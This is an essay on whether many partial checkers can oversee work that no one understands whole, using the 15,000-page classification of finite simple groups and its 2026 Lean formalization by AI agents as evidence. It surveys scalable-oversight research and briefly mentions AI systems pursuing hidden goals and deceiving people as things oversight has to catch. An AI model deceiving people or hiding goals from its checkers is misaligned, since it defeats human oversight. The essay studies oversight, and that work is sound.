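# Can many partial checkers oversee work that no single person understands? Evidence from very large mathematical proofs

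## What does it mean to oversee work that nobody understands as a whole?

Scalable oversight is AI researchers' term for methods by which people, often helped by AI, judge work that is too hard or too large for them to judge directly. Definitions in the field mostly stress difficulty. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the problem of supervising AI that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. In practice, size seems to be the more pressing problem. AI systems now write three quarters or more of the new code at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, by the companies' own figures. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that this volume threatens to overwhelm human reviewers long before any of the code is too hard for experts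 to understand. It quotes Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

The natural response is to divide the reading among many people. Suppose an AI system delivers control software for a power grid, ten thousand pages of code and argument, and a regulator hires two hundred engineers to read fifty pages each. Each engineer is a partial checker, a person or program that examines only one part of a piece of work and takes the other parts on trust. The division into parts is a decomposition. Where one engineer's pages depend on another's, the exact statement that one part supplies and the other relies on is an interface. An interface might state, for example, that a certain signal never arrives late. The regulator ends up with two hundred signed approvals, but nobody has read the whole. It isn't obvious that the approvals together are a good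 reason to switch the software on.

Even people who want stricter review no longer ask for one reader who understands everything. Bodkin and colleagues propose audits in which developers must explain their work, without AI assistance, to independent auditors, and development stops if they can't. But a team passes if its members can together explain all the key aspects.

Partial checkers can be useful even when each of them knows very little. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) begins with the example of a cardiologist who cannot name a patient's illness but can say that it isn't heart disease. In the paper's scheme, every question has K possible answers, each answer belongs to one specialist, and a specialist picked at random says only whether that answer is right. Among the questions on which the specialist says no, let q be the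 share on which the AI system avoided the rejected answer. The system always avoids the rejected answer when it is right, and avoids it by luck with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1) when it is wrong, so its accuracy can be estimated as A = (K − 1)q − (K − 2). With four options and q = 5/6, the estimated accuracy is one half. Matching the precision of full answers takes 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many rejections, or five times as many in this example. The method estimates the system's accuracy over many questions but doesn't establish whether any particular answer is right.

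### Building a large judgement out of small ones

A more ambitious idea is to get a verdict on a single large piece of work from people who never see all of it. *Factored Cognition*, a project page from the non-profit research group Ought, describes this as solving hard problems with "small and mostly context-free contributions" from people who don't know the big picture. The page introduces the idea with a thought experiment in which someone has fifteen minutes and a computer to answer a question. That person then gets a hundred equally able assistants, who each have fifteen minutes of their own but work so fast that their answers come back immediately. If each assistant also has a hundred assistants, the second layer contains ten thousand people, all helping to answer the original question. The factored cognition hypothesis is that any task can be divided this way until each piece is small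 enough for one person to do in a short time.

The same idea underlies iterated amplification, a training method that Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) proposed in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* for tasks "beyond human scale", such as designing a city's transit system. A person H breaks a question into subquestions, copies of an AI system X answer them, and H combines the results into a final answer. X then learns to predict these final answers. At first X answers at random, so H does all the work and X learns only the easy questions. Once X can handle easy questions alone, H can use it for parts of slightly harder ones, and X learns to answer those harder questions too. For the transit system, one copy of X might estimate the cost and another how well the routes serve some group of passengers, and H would weigh the results. If all goes well, X ends up approximating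 an enormous team of copies of H, although nobody has ever judged a hard answer directly.

Christiano and his co-authors tried the method on five toy problems. In one, X is given a rule for scrambling 64 items and must work out where an item lands after many scramblings. The problem can be split in half, because 2k scramblings are k scramblings followed by k more. X learned all five problems almost as fast as a system that learned from the correct answers, and it needed tens of thousands of sample decompositions where the other system needed tens of millions of answers. However, a hand-written program, not a person, divided the problems, and Christiano and his co-authors concede that the results leave open whether people could divide realistic tasks in the same way. The finished system is also harder to inspect because it answers in one step and keeps no record of the division, so it may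 reach its answers by a quite different method from H's. Bodkin and colleagues know of no leading lab that uses a scalable oversight protocol of this sort in production.

All of this rests on the assumptions that the task can be divided, that a person can judge each part alone, and that correct parts combine into a correct whole. These assumptions are easy to grant for the scrambled items, but each can fail elsewhere.

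A reader who has worked through half a mathematics textbook solves the next problem with concepts that took weeks to form, and it's unclear how dividing the problem among many people with fifteen minutes each would replace those concepts. *Capability amplification* calls such a limit an obstruction, meaning a measure of ability that dividing work among assistants cannot always increase. If an obstruction exists, adding more layers of assistants may not help at all.

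Researchers can test whether people are able to judge one part of an argument alone. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time*, Ought (2020) asked an expert to read a film review by Roger Ebert and make a true or false claim about it, supported by subclaims and short quotations. A second expert picked quotations to rebut the claim. Other participants then rated one step each without seeing the rest, and an argument passed only if all its steps passed. Under the best scoring rule, which the researchers chose after seeing the data, 10 of the 24 arguments for true claims passed, as did 1 of the 25 for false claims. People who saw only the claims did no better than chance. The method can therefore catch some false claims, but participants disagreed widely about the same step, and other scoring rules did much worse.

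Part of the trouble was that a quotation, read alone, could make a claim seem more than 60% likely when the full text made it less than 10% likely. In one review, the words "kids" and "brats" suggested that a group of activists were in high school. They were older, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and no short quotation conveyed it.

If every part of a deductive argument is correct, the whole is correct by definition, but correct assessments of separate pieces of evidence can add up to a badly overconfident conclusion. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, imagine ten research papers, each with some evidence that a new AI system is not pursuing a hidden goal. Every paper may be right within its stated uncertainty. But if all ten depend on the same doubtful theory of how such systems behave, anyone who counts them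 as ten independent findings will be far too confident, even though no reviewer of a single paper has made a mistake.

### Four ways to go wrong

A small invented proof makes the possible failures easier to tell apart. The claim is that n³ − n is a multiple of 24 whenever n is an odd whole number (for n = 5, it is 120). The author divides the proof into five parts and gives each to a different checker.

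1. If n = 3k, then n³ − n is a multiple of 3.
2. If n = 3k + 1, then n³ − n is a multiple of 3.
3. If n = 3k + 2, then n³ − n is a multiple of 3.
4. If n is odd, then n³ − n is a multiple of 8.
5. Any multiple of both 3 and 8 is a multiple of 24.

All five statements are true, and together they prove the claim. Now suppose that in part 2 the author expands (3k + 1)³ as 27k³ + 1, forgetting the middle terms, 27k² + 9k. This is an error inside a part. Subtracting n leaves 27k³ − 3k, which happens to be a multiple of 3 as well. The part therefore reaches a true conclusion by a false step, which can be fixed in one line. The checker of part 2 has everything needed to notice the error.

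Suppose instead that the author forgets the case n = 3k + 2. Four checkers each receive one of the four parts and correctly report that it is sound, because none of the parts contains the error. To find the missing case, someone has to check whether 3k and 3k + 1 cover every number, which cannot be done by checking either case on its own.

Or the parts may not fit. The author of part 4 observes that n³ − n equals n(n − 1)(n + 1), that n − 1 and n + 1 are both even, and that the product is therefore a multiple of 4. That is true. Part 5, about multiples of 3 and 8, is true as well. But part 4 now supplies a 4 where part 5 relies on an 8, and the most that follows is that n³ − n is a multiple of 12. Only a person with both statements in view can see the mismatch. (One of two neighbouring even numbers is always a multiple of 4, so here the repair is easy.)

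Finally, the proof may correctly answer the wrong question. Perhaps the client wanted the result for every whole number, but somebody added the word "odd" when writing out the assignment. Every part is right, the parts fit and none is missing, but what the client now believes is false, because n³ − n is 6 when n = 2. The bad expansion, the missing case and the stray 4 all left the conclusion true. An argument has a gap if it needs a step or case that it does not establish, whether or not its conclusion is true, so a count of gaps can differ greatly from a count of false theorems.

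Experiments have also produced failures that lie outside every part. Under a different scoring rule, nine false claims got through Ought's film-review test, and in eight of those cases the judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. One argument was that a reviewer was glad to see a film's political statement reach the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims sounded right, but none of them showed that the political statement was what pleased the reviewer, who in fact cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The opposing expert could reply only with quotations, which made it hard to show that evidence was missing.

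*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that comes close to the wrong-question case. The researchers had an AI model split questions into subtasks, gave people the subtasks on which the model was unsure, and let the model assemble the final answer. Accuracy rose by 10 to 25 percentage points on three sets of questions that split into independent pieces, such as questions of fact and questions about a long text. It did not rise on three sets that tested whether people could detect deception. The researchers suspect that the subtasks covered what a conversation was about rather than whether the AI in it was deceiving anyone. The comparison used only 191 questions, so the exact gains are unreliable. The lack of any gain on all three deception sets is harder to attribute to chance, though that is still possible with so few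 questions.

### Why very long proofs are a useful test

To find out what checkers miss, a researcher needs some other way of knowing the truth. Bowman and colleagues chose tasks that specialists can do and lay people cannot, then scored lay people with AI help against the specialists. This design covers only work that somebody can already judge. In very long proofs, the partial checkers were themselves the specialists, and nobody more expert could check their work. Errors that come to light can still be counted, because the standard of correctness is clear, the records go back decades, and mathematicians can usually say which step failed and whether the theorem survived. The main case is the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem whose original proof ran to about 15,000 pages and passed a full computer check in October 2026. *Group Knowledge and Mathematical Collaboration* (Habgood-Coote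 and Tanswell, 2023) calls it the most famous modern collaborative proof effort, and *Big mathematics* (Remmert and Waldecker, 2026) describes it as possibly the first instance of a kind of mathematics that depends on trust and consensus among many people. Proofs are also a favourable test of partial checking, since their parts have exact statements, correct parts that fit do combine into a correct whole, and the mathematicians who wrote them generally wanted to be right.

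The computer check relies on a proof assistant such as Lean, software in which people or AI systems write a proof so that a computer can check every step. Rewriting ordinary mathematics in this form is slow because, as Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains, a proof for human readers skips many obvious steps, while Lean needs all of them. The kernel, a small core program that does little except apply the rules of the logic, accepts or rejects the proof. Authors may find their steps by insight, by search or with unreliable tools, because no step counts until the kernel accepts it, and a reader who trusts the kernel need not trust the author. In the invented proof, the kernel would reject the bad expansion. It would not accept the theorem while the case n = 3k + 2 was missing, nor would it accept a multiple of 4 where part 5 needs a multiple of 8. But it would accept the finished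 theorem about odd numbers even if the client had wanted a different theorem.

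## How was a 15,000-page proof divided and checked?

The classification of finite simple groups is a theorem about symmetry. A cube has 24 rotations that leave it looking the same. Doing any two of them in a row has the same effect as one of the 24, and each can be undone by one of the 24. A collection of transformations with these two properties is a group.

Many groups break down into smaller ones. To break down a group G, one needs a smaller group N inside it such that gng⁻¹ belongs to N for every g in G and every n in N. The two pieces are then N and the group that remains when every member of N counts as doing nothing. The 24 rotations of a cube break down completely into pieces with 2, 2, 2 and 3 members, much as 24 factors into 2 × 2 × 2 × 3. The 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron form a group that can't be broken down, even though 60 isn't prime. Mathematicians call such a group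 simple. Unlike prime factors, which multiply to give only one number, the same pieces can form many different groups. Ronald Solomon notes in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* that there are billions of groups with 1,024 members, all built from ten copies of the same two-member piece.

The theorem lists all the finite simple groups. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the announcement by the company that ran the computer check, gives the list as follows:

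- the cyclic groups with a prime number of members, such as the five turns of a regular pentagon;
- the alternating groups, which consist of the rearrangements of five or more symbols that take an even number of swaps;
- sixteen infinite families of groups of Lie type, most of which arise from matrices over finite number systems;
- 26 sporadic groups that fit no family, from one with 7,920 members to the Monster, with about 8 × 10⁵³.

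Every group on the list needs a proof that it exists, and for the Monster this was a major achievement. Most of the difficulty, though, lies in showing that the list is complete, which no number of examples can do. The proof has to assume only that a group is finite and simple, and show from this that it must be on the list. A reader could find the forgotten case in the invented proof about n³ − n by counting remainders, but a case forgotten here might be a group that nobody has imagined. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell report that John Thompson, who won a Fields Medal for his part in the work, answered "absolutely not. No chance" when the group theorist David Goldschmidt asked whether he could find the one group that the classification had missed, supposing that St Peter would let him into heaven only if he did.

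An omission would also damage other theorems, because since about 1980 group theorists have attacked problems by reducing them to questions about the groups on the list. This worked so well that hardly any of the major problems open before 1980 were still open in 2004, according to Michael Aschbacher, a leading author of the proof, in an article excerpted in MacTutor's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups*.

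### Dividing the search

The proof follows Richard Brauer's 1954 strategy of studying simple groups through the centralizers of their involutions. An involution is a transformation that undoes itself when repeated, such as a half-turn. The centralizer of an involution z is the set of all members g of the group that commute with it, meaning that gz = zg. In the rotation group of the dodecahedron, the centralizer of a half-turn has only four members: that half-turn, two others about axes at right angles to it, and the rotation that does nothing. No other finite simple group has an involution with a centralizer of this form. Brauer's idea was that a centralizer would generally narrow down the whole group in this way. Solomon (1995) explains in *On Finite Simple Groups and Their Classification* that group theorists could then take one possible centralizer at a time and find every simple group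 containing an involution with that centralizer.

The strategy needs an involution to start from. In 1963 Thompson and Walter Feit proved the odd order theorem, which implies that every finite simple group except the cyclic ones has an even number of members and therefore contains an involution. The proof took 255 pages, but the rest of the classification needed only one short, exact statement from it, which is about as good an interface as a divided proof can have. Many group theorists studied the proof anyway because, as Solomon recalls, it was hard to go on working in the field without its methods.

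The remaining problem was to find out which centralizers could occur, and group theorists split it into four main cases: small odd, small even, large odd and large even. For a group of n × n matrices, "small" and "large" refer roughly to n, and "odd" and "even" to the size of the number system from which the entries come. But an unknown simple group might not consist of matrices, so the cases needed definitions that assume only that the group is simple. Gorenstein (1978), in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups*, gives one for an early version of the odd/even split. A group is of component type if the centralizer of some involution, apart from a part of odd size, contains a nearly simple group in a suitable position. Every other group is of noncomponent type, so no group can fall between the two.

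Omissions are easier to make further down in the proof. One theorem in Gorenstein's account covers the simple groups that are small in a particular technical sense. Its proof considers about 30 possible internal structures, each of which needs its own analysis, and 19 of them belong to only one group. The theorem makes up most of one of Gorenstein's four main categories, and that category took about 3,000 journal pages.

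The parts also depend on one another in a way that the five parts of the invented proof did not. Each case assumes that G is a smallest possible exception to the theorem, so every simple group inside G is already on the list. This let people work on large groups before others had finished with small ones. It also meant that discovering a new group could reopen earlier work. Gorenstein warned that mathematicians would have to go back and consider the new group as a possible component of the centralizers in larger groups.

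In 1978 nobody had proved that the Monster existed, so the classifiers continued their work by referring to a group "of monster type", meaning any simple group with the Monster's size and the properties already established for it. They handled one of the families of Lie type the same way. Anyone who used these results could see exactly which question was still open.

In 1972 Gorenstein set out a 16-step plan for finishing the proof. Parts of it were obsolete within months, but it gave younger mathematicians problems to work on. Solomon recalls that no other leading group theorist then expected the classification to be finished before the end of the century. By 1976 almost all of them thought the problem was essentially solved, and six mathematicians had claimed the remaining major pieces.

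Accounts differ on how centrally the work was organized. *Whither Mathematics?* (Davies, 2004) describes a consortium led by Gorenstein that assigned packages of work to groups around the world. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, relying on the history in Steingart's *A Group Theory of Group Theory* (2012), describe a looser arrangement, with no managing team and no clearing house for results. More than a hundred mathematicians took part. They took up problems because the larger effort needed them and dropped work when they found that somebody else was already doing it. Gorenstein came closest to being a manager, mainly because he kept track of what remained. In his 1978 lecture he could list every open case of the theorem on groups of component type: one infinite family of possible components and 16 individual ones.

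Nobody seems to have kept an equally good record of what the finished proof contained. In 1978 Gorenstein expected at least 5,000 pages. Around 1980 he estimated 5,000 to 10,000 pages in 300 to 500 papers, and by 1994 he and his co-authors estimated 10,000 to 15,000 pages. Axiom gives roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 authors. Even the date of completion is uncertain. Gorenstein first wrote August 1980 and then changed it to February 1981. Aschbacher's *Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* gives the summer of 1980 "to the extent that I can reconstruct things", and credits Solomon with the last piece. Solomon's abstract for a talk, *Highlights from the Classification of the Finite Simple Groups* (Texas State University, 2023), says a "first draft" was complete in 2004. The later date allows for a serious gap in the part on quasithin groups, the small even ones.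 But the uncertainty over 1980 and 1981, and over which papers belonged to the proof, suggests that the group theorists had no full dependency graph, a map of which statements rest on which others.

### Who read what

Journals normally send a paper to at least one referee before accepting it, but for the longest papers in the classification this check was sometimes weak. Gorenstein reviewed a long 1969 paper by John Walter for *Mathematical Reviews*, which summarises published work, and admitted that he had not read the argument in complete detail. When an interviewer asked him about this in 1981, he replied, "I said I couldn't. Neither could the referee." Paul Fong made a similar admission in his review of a 260-page paper by Alperin, Brauer and Gorenstein. These are only a few cases, and other reviewers did read closely. Thompson, for example, found a whole series of errors in a paper by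 Gorenstein and Walter. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell, who report all these reviews, concede that nobody can now say how many referees read a paper in full.

Much of the careful reading took place in seminars. According to Solomon, individuals and seminar groups made serious efforts to work through most of the papers that appeared between 1960 and 1975, although many ran to 200 pages. Then at least 3,000 pages of dense preprints arrived between 1976 and 1980, and the readers could not keep up. As a result, the papers meant to finish the proof received less scrutiny than the earlier ones. Geoffrey Mason's 800-page typescript on the quasithin groups was never published, and Aschbacher noted in his early account that at least a thousand pages of the proof had yet to appear.

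Steingart found that the group theorists relied partly on personal trust. They met often, exchanged graduate students and sent each other preprints, and they accepted some papers they could not follow partly because they knew the author. They also knew which authors to be careful with, such as Walter, who was notorious for small mistakes. But the network was close-knit, and outsiders found it hard to contribute, so they were also poorly placed to check the work. Schievelbusch's *Report on a Talk on the Classification of Finite Simple Groups* describes a study of communication that centres on just twenty core mathematicians.

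None of them claimed that the result was free of errors. At the 1978 International Congress of Mathematicians in Helsinki, Gorenstein said that it seemed humanly impossible to avoid local errors in very long papers. He said of the 4,000 pages that already existed that "there is no doubt that there are many such errors". He and his colleagues had been hurrying to finish and had little time to review earlier work, and he expected that re-examining the entire proof would be the first major task after the classification.

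Group theorists called an error local if an expert could repair it with known methods and without changing the final result. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell call a proof fixable if all its errors are local. They point out that this makes the proof's standing depend on the people around it, since no single mathematician could repair every part. There is also no clear line between local and serious errors, and it may be impossible to tell which kind an error is until somebody has tried to fix it.

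In 1982, Gorenstein explained why experts were so confident that no serious error remained. So many people had worked on simple groups, often from different perspectives, that every important configuration must have been seen repeatedly. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell reply that this holds only if people kept reading the long papers after 1980 and made public what they found. Mathematicians who notice an error often just write to the author. Gorenstein's argument also holds only if the perspectives were really different. Many of the readers had learned their methods from the same few papers and from one another, which makes it more likely that several of them overlooked an error for the same reason (a correlated miss).

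In *Highly complex proofs and implications of such proofs*, Aschbacher (2005) writes that it is impossible to write out a very long and complicated argument without error, and asks whether such a "proof" is really a proof. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh (2005) quote him more briefly: "The probability of error is one". Yet Davies reports that Aschbacher also regarded the classification as robust, because a moderate amount of extra work had closed every gap found so far.

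These views are compatible, since a proof that certainly contains errors can still be very likely to reach a true conclusion. Davies objects that past repairs do not guarantee future ones, and compares the proof to a web that may catch most flies but still have a hole large enough for one to get through. The objection is fair, but Aschbacher's evidence still has some weight. If fatal errors were common, decades of repairs should have turned one up, unless such errors are also much harder to notice. Aschbacher accepted that someone might one day discover a new simple group. He thought one resembling the known groups might do little harm, but a quite different one would reopen the whole problem.

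### Does anyone understand the whole proof?

Davies wrote in 2004 that the proof "would not be comprehensible to any single individual". Even if the group theorists managed to rewrite it, he expected fewer than a dozen people to have a reasonably comprehensive understanding of its main lines.

An article on the website of the mathematics magazine *Plus* puts the point more strongly, stating that nobody in the world today completely understands the whole proof. A reader signing as Ron Solomon, apparently the group theorist, objects to the implication in a comment. He grants that complete understanding is a high standard, but argues that Thompson, Aschbacher and Richard Lyons understand the proof at least as well as Gorenstein did, and that Stephen Smith, Solomon and probably several others "come pretty close". He also argues that Gorenstein's overall perspective did not die with him in 1992,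 citing a prize-winning book in which Aschbacher, Lyons, Smith and Solomon set out the structure of the proof.

The two sides are partly talking about different things. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell distinguish understanding a proof from having worked through it. Understanding it means grasping its shape and knowing how its key steps go. Gorenstein probably had the best overview of anyone, yet he could not follow Walter's paper. Understanding the proof as well as he did is therefore an achievement, but it does not require having checked every step. Solomon told an interviewer that he doesn't know of anyone who has read everything. So the claim that nobody understands the whole proof seems wrong about the strategy but very probably right about the details.

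A person who knows the strategy can notice a missing case or two parts that don't fit, but may not know about a false step in somebody else's paper. Habgood-Coote and Tanswell conclude that the group theorists knew the proof only collectively, with the authors knowing their own parts and a few people at the centre knowing how the parts fitted together. Some of this knowledge had never been written down, and the experts who could repair the errors were getting older.

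### Writing the proof again

Gorenstein worried in 1983 that the proof would end up "buried within the dusty pages of forgotten journals". He and Lyons had already started on a replacement, and they recruited Solomon in 1982. The second-generation proof, as group theorists call it, was meant to correct local errors, use later ideas and make clear how the parts connect. They expected it to need 3,000 to 4,000 pages.

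The new series of books aims to prove as much as possible itself and to list explicitly everything it takes from elsewhere. In the original proof, authors often relied on "well-known" results whose proofs were scattered through the literature or, as Aschbacher noted in 2004, did not appear in it at all. A checker trying to confirm that one paper proved what another relied on might therefore find no published proof. When Solomon described the new series' list of background results in 1995, it consisted mainly of textbook material, the odd order theorem and a related result on certain small groups of Lie type, and the existence, uniqueness and basic properties of the 26 sporadic groups.

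By 2018 the list had grown. The authors had added another team's work that helps to identify groups of Lie type, and had decided to cite Aschbacher and Smith's two-volume treatment of the quasithin groups, published in 2004. Someone who read every volume of the series would therefore still be a partial checker, but could say exactly what they still had to take on trust.

Even here, a sensible change to one part of the proof left a gap beside it. The plan in the first volume used a number e(G), which measures roughly how large an even group G is, and counted some groups with e(G) = 3 as small. The planners expected the work on quasithin groups to cover them. Aschbacher and Smith, who already had an enormous task, kept to the original definition, with e(G) at most 2, so nothing in the new proof covered those groups. Aschbacher had dealt with e(G) = 3 in the original proof, but he used a narrower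 definition of "even" than the new series does, so his argument does not carry over as it stands. The gap did not harm the theorem, because everyone involved knew about it and Solomon described it in his 2018 progress report.

Writing the second-generation proof was a far more demanding check than most referees could apply, because the mathematicians involved had to reconsider the arguments instead of merely reading them. But they had also worked on the original proof, so they may have overlooked some of the same errors, and their own volumes have needed a page of corrections. A proof by another route would be stronger evidence. *Afterword to the article “A brief history of the classification”* (Solomon, 2018) describes two further projects, one led by Meierfrankenfeld, Stellmacher and Stroth and the other by Aschbacher. If these and the second-generation proof were all completed, mathematicians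 would have two substantially different treatments of most of the classification, though the odd order theorem would still rest on Feit and Thompson's argument.

Progress on the series has been slow. Six volumes appeared between 1994 and 2005, and the seventh only in 2018. In 2018 Solomon expected twelve volumes and hoped to finish by 2023. That year, Capdeboscq, Lyons and Solomon (2023), in *The Classification of the Finite Simple Groups, Number 10*, completed the identification of a difficult class that includes 11 of the 26 sporadic groups. This leaves two items from Solomon's 2018 list of unfinished work: the groups with e(G) = 3, and a case that depends largely on a 600-page manuscript by Gernot Stroth. In April 2026, six months before the computer check, highergeometer (2026) wrote on social media that the proof was still not fully written out in self-contained form and depended on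 thousands of pages of background material.

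## Which gaps in that proof went unnoticed, and how were they found?

Group theorists kept finding gaps in the classification for more than twenty years after they first called it finished. They closed most of them quickly, as Aschbacher recalled in a 2004 article excerpted by MacTutor, but a few lasted much longer. Geoffrey Mason never finished a large piece of the proof that his colleagues counted as done. Group theorists missed a small case because a number in an older paper was wrong. John Walter's proof of an important theorem rested on a false statement, which apparently went unnoticed for forty years, until AI agents tried to translate the proof into Lean.

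### The quasithin groups

The largest gap concerned the small even groups, which group theorists call quasithin. If a group G has a subgroup P whose size is 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of 2, the elements g of G for which gPg⁻¹ = P form a 2-local subgroup of G. An even group is quasithin if none of its 2-local subgroups contains three commuting elements of the same odd prime order p that generate p³ different products. For p = 3, these would be three elements that each do nothing when repeated three times and that together generate 27 different products. Solomon's 2018 progress report defines the condition e(G) ≤ 2 in exactly this way and credits the measure e(G) to Thompson.

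Mason announced in about 1980 that he had classified the quasithin groups. According to *Quasithin Groups* (Aschbacher, 1998), only a few people had a copy of his unpublished manuscript. Because it circulated slowly, one section at a time, group theorists did not realise until the 1990s that it was incomplete. A reader who had several sections could check each one and reasonably assume that the rest would follow.

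Gorenstein announced in 1983 that the classification was complete. The Wikipedia article *Classification of finite simple groups* calls this premature and says he had been misinformed about the quasithin groups. His record of the remaining work was only as accurate as what the specialists told him. Once he and others believed that Mason had finished the quasithin case, they had little reason to work on it themselves.

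Aschbacher made the first attempt at a repair, writing a treatment that began where Mason's manuscript ended and assumed the results Mason said he had proved. But the part that Mason did cover also seemed to lack some lemmas (the smaller results from which a proof is built). Aschbacher admitted that he had read the manuscript only superficially. He thought Mason had seriously addressed the difficulties and could produce a proof with enough work, but Mason had moved on to moonshine, a subject that connects the Monster with number theory, and no longer wanted to finish.

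In January 1996 Aschbacher and Stephen Smith started again, aiming to prove a more general theorem than Mason's. Their joint progress report, also called *Quasithin Groups* (1998), describes considerable progress after two years. The complete proof appeared in 2004, in two volumes totalling 1,221 pages, and revealed no new simple group. The classification had therefore lacked a complete argument for this part for more than two decades, and the part eventually needed about 8% as many pages as the whole original proof. In *An enormous theorem*, Elwes (2006) quotes Aschbacher as saying that, to his knowledge, the new result "closes the last gap in the original proof", and that the classification could therefore count as a theorem "for the moment".

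### The wrong multiplier

The proof seemed complete for four years. In 2008 Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon published a short paper on a case that the original proof had left out.

The case arose because a centralizer may contain a cover of a simple group instead of the group itself, so anyone who follows Brauer's strategy has to consider covers too. A cover has extra members that commute with everything, and it becomes the simple group when those members are treated as doing nothing. (A simple group with an unrelated group placed beside it is not a cover.) For example, the group SL₂(5) is a cover of a simple group with 60 members. SL₂(5) consists of the 120 2 × 2 matrices with determinant 1 whose entries come from the number system with five elements. Treating each matrix as the same as its negative leaves the 60-member simple group, which has the same structure as the rotation group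 of the dodecahedron.

A simple group's Schur multiplier determines which covers it has. The sporadic group M22, which has 443,520 members, has a multiplier of size 12, so the extra part of a cover can have 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12 members. In *Schur Multipliers of the Mathieu Groups*, Burgoyne and Fong (1966) calculated the multipliers of M22 and the four other Mathieu groups. They treated M22 separately because its calculation was more involved, and got a size of 3. Two years later they published a correction that raised it to 6. This was also wrong, and Pierre Mazet established the correct value only in 1979.

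If the multiplier had size 6, M22 would have no covers with an extra part of 4 or 12 members. A group theorist who relied on the published value would have dealt with the other covers correctly but left out those two. The Wikipedia article calls the omission a minor gap, and Harada and Solomon filled it in eight pages. Once again, no new simple group appeared.

The timing matters more here than the size of the repair. Mazet published the correct value before anyone announced that the classification was complete, but the missing case did not appear in print until 29 years after Mazet's paper. Correcting the number in one paper did not correct the arguments elsewhere that depended on it, and someone still had to remember or discover which arguments those were. A dependency graph would have shown them directly.

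Burgoyne and Fong's paper also gave the multiplier of M12 as 1, when it is 2. For M23, another of the five groups, they gave a second, entirely independent argument for part of their result, and there they were right. A single example can't show that the second argument was the reason, since M23 may have been easier.

### The Unbalanced Group Theorem

Even after these repairs, the classification relied on a false statement in John Walter's 1986 proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem. The theorem identifies the groups that have a particular irregularity in the centralizers of their involutions.

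Cook (2026) defines unbalanced groups in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*. Let O(G) be the largest normal subgroup of G with an odd number of members. A subgroup must be normal to serve as one of the pieces when G is broken down. Let C(t) be the centralizer of an involution t. Then G is unbalanced if O(C(t)) is not contained in O(G) for some involution t.

When G is a simple group that contains an involution, O(G) contains only the element that does nothing, so G is unbalanced exactly when some C(t) has a normal subgroup of odd size greater than 1. The dodecahedron's rotation group is balanced, because its involutions have centralizers of size 4, which contain no such subgroup. The group of even rearrangements of seven symbols is unbalanced. Let t swap symbols 1 and 2 and also swap 3 and 4. Its centralizer has 24 members, including the two that only cycle symbols 5, 6 and 7. Together with the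 rearrangement that does nothing, these two form a normal subgroup of size 3.

Odd-sized parts of this kind can obscure the structure that a group theorist is trying to recognise, which gets in the way of Brauer's strategy. For example, group theorists had to ignore "a part of odd size" when defining component type. The Unbalanced Group Theorem limits which groups can have this problem, which helps group theorists identify a whole group from what they know about its centralizers.

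Walter's proof depended on the assumption that a certain operation, which leads from one simple group to a related one, never leads from a group inside a particular family to one outside it. 机器之心's *数十agent，24天挑战数学界巨型工程，还揪出40年前漏洞* (2026), the fullest news report on the project, explains how the AI agents refuted this with a group called PSL₂(49).

PSL₂(49) has 58,800 members and is built in the same way as the 60-member group above, but with the number system of 49 elements instead of five. Raising every element of this number system to the seventh power is a symmetry of its arithmetic. Doing it twice brings every element back to where it started, so the symmetry is an involution. It fixes only the elements of a smaller number system with seven elements. Applied to the entries of the matrices in PSL₂(49), it fixes a copy of PSL₂(7), which has 168 members.

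Walter's family contains PSL₂(49) but excludes PSL₂(7) because, according to 虎嗅网's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), 7 is a Mersenne prime, a prime that is one less than a power of 2. The operation can therefore lead out of the family, by taking PSL₂(49) to PSL₂(7). The mistake is easy to miss because the same operation takes PSL₂(121) to PSL₂(11), and 11 is not a Mersenne prime, so a reader who tried that example would not have found this mistake.

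The counterexample invalidated the proof of the Unbalanced Group Theorem that Axiom had meant to rely on, though it did not refute the theorem itself. Axiom could have borrowed the argument from the second-generation proof, but according to 虎嗅网, that would have brought in many new results that also needed checking. Axiom instead consulted two of that proof's authors, Lyons and Solomon. The key idea for a new argument came from a theory Solomon had put forward in 1976 about the largest components that can occur in the centralizers of involutions.

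The agents then proved a new theorem, "Preservation of simple tops", which gives conditions under which a particular simple piece is preserved in passing between certain subgroups. Together with results already in the literature, this theorem was enough to prove the Unbalanced Group Theorem in the form that the classification needs. It is one result in a 35-page paper on the repair. After the formalization was finished, Axiom's mathematicians found a shorter argument that uses the methods of the original proof and makes the new theorem unnecessary.

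That shorter route uses only known methods, so the error turned out to be local in the group theorists' own sense. The gap therefore looks less serious than it does in 虎嗅网, which describes the proof as a 15,000-page edifice that might have collapsed at any moment.

Group theorists already knew to be careful with Walter's papers, but their caution did not lead anyone to publish the problem in the 1986 proof. This may be because the people best able to find it were by then writing a second-generation proof and had little reason to check every line of an argument they were going to replace.

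### What the computer check found

Axiom's project was partly an audit of all the earlier human checking. Over 24 days in October 2026, dozens of AI agents, directed by the company's mathematicians and engineers, wrote about 43.1 million lines of Lean, or nearly 3,000 for each page of the original proof. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports 2.05 million separate declarations and lists 715 papers and books among the sources. The formalization could expose errors in the original proof because it follows that proof rather than the second-generation one. The check settles the theorem, apart from the tests that Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends for any Lean code written by AI.

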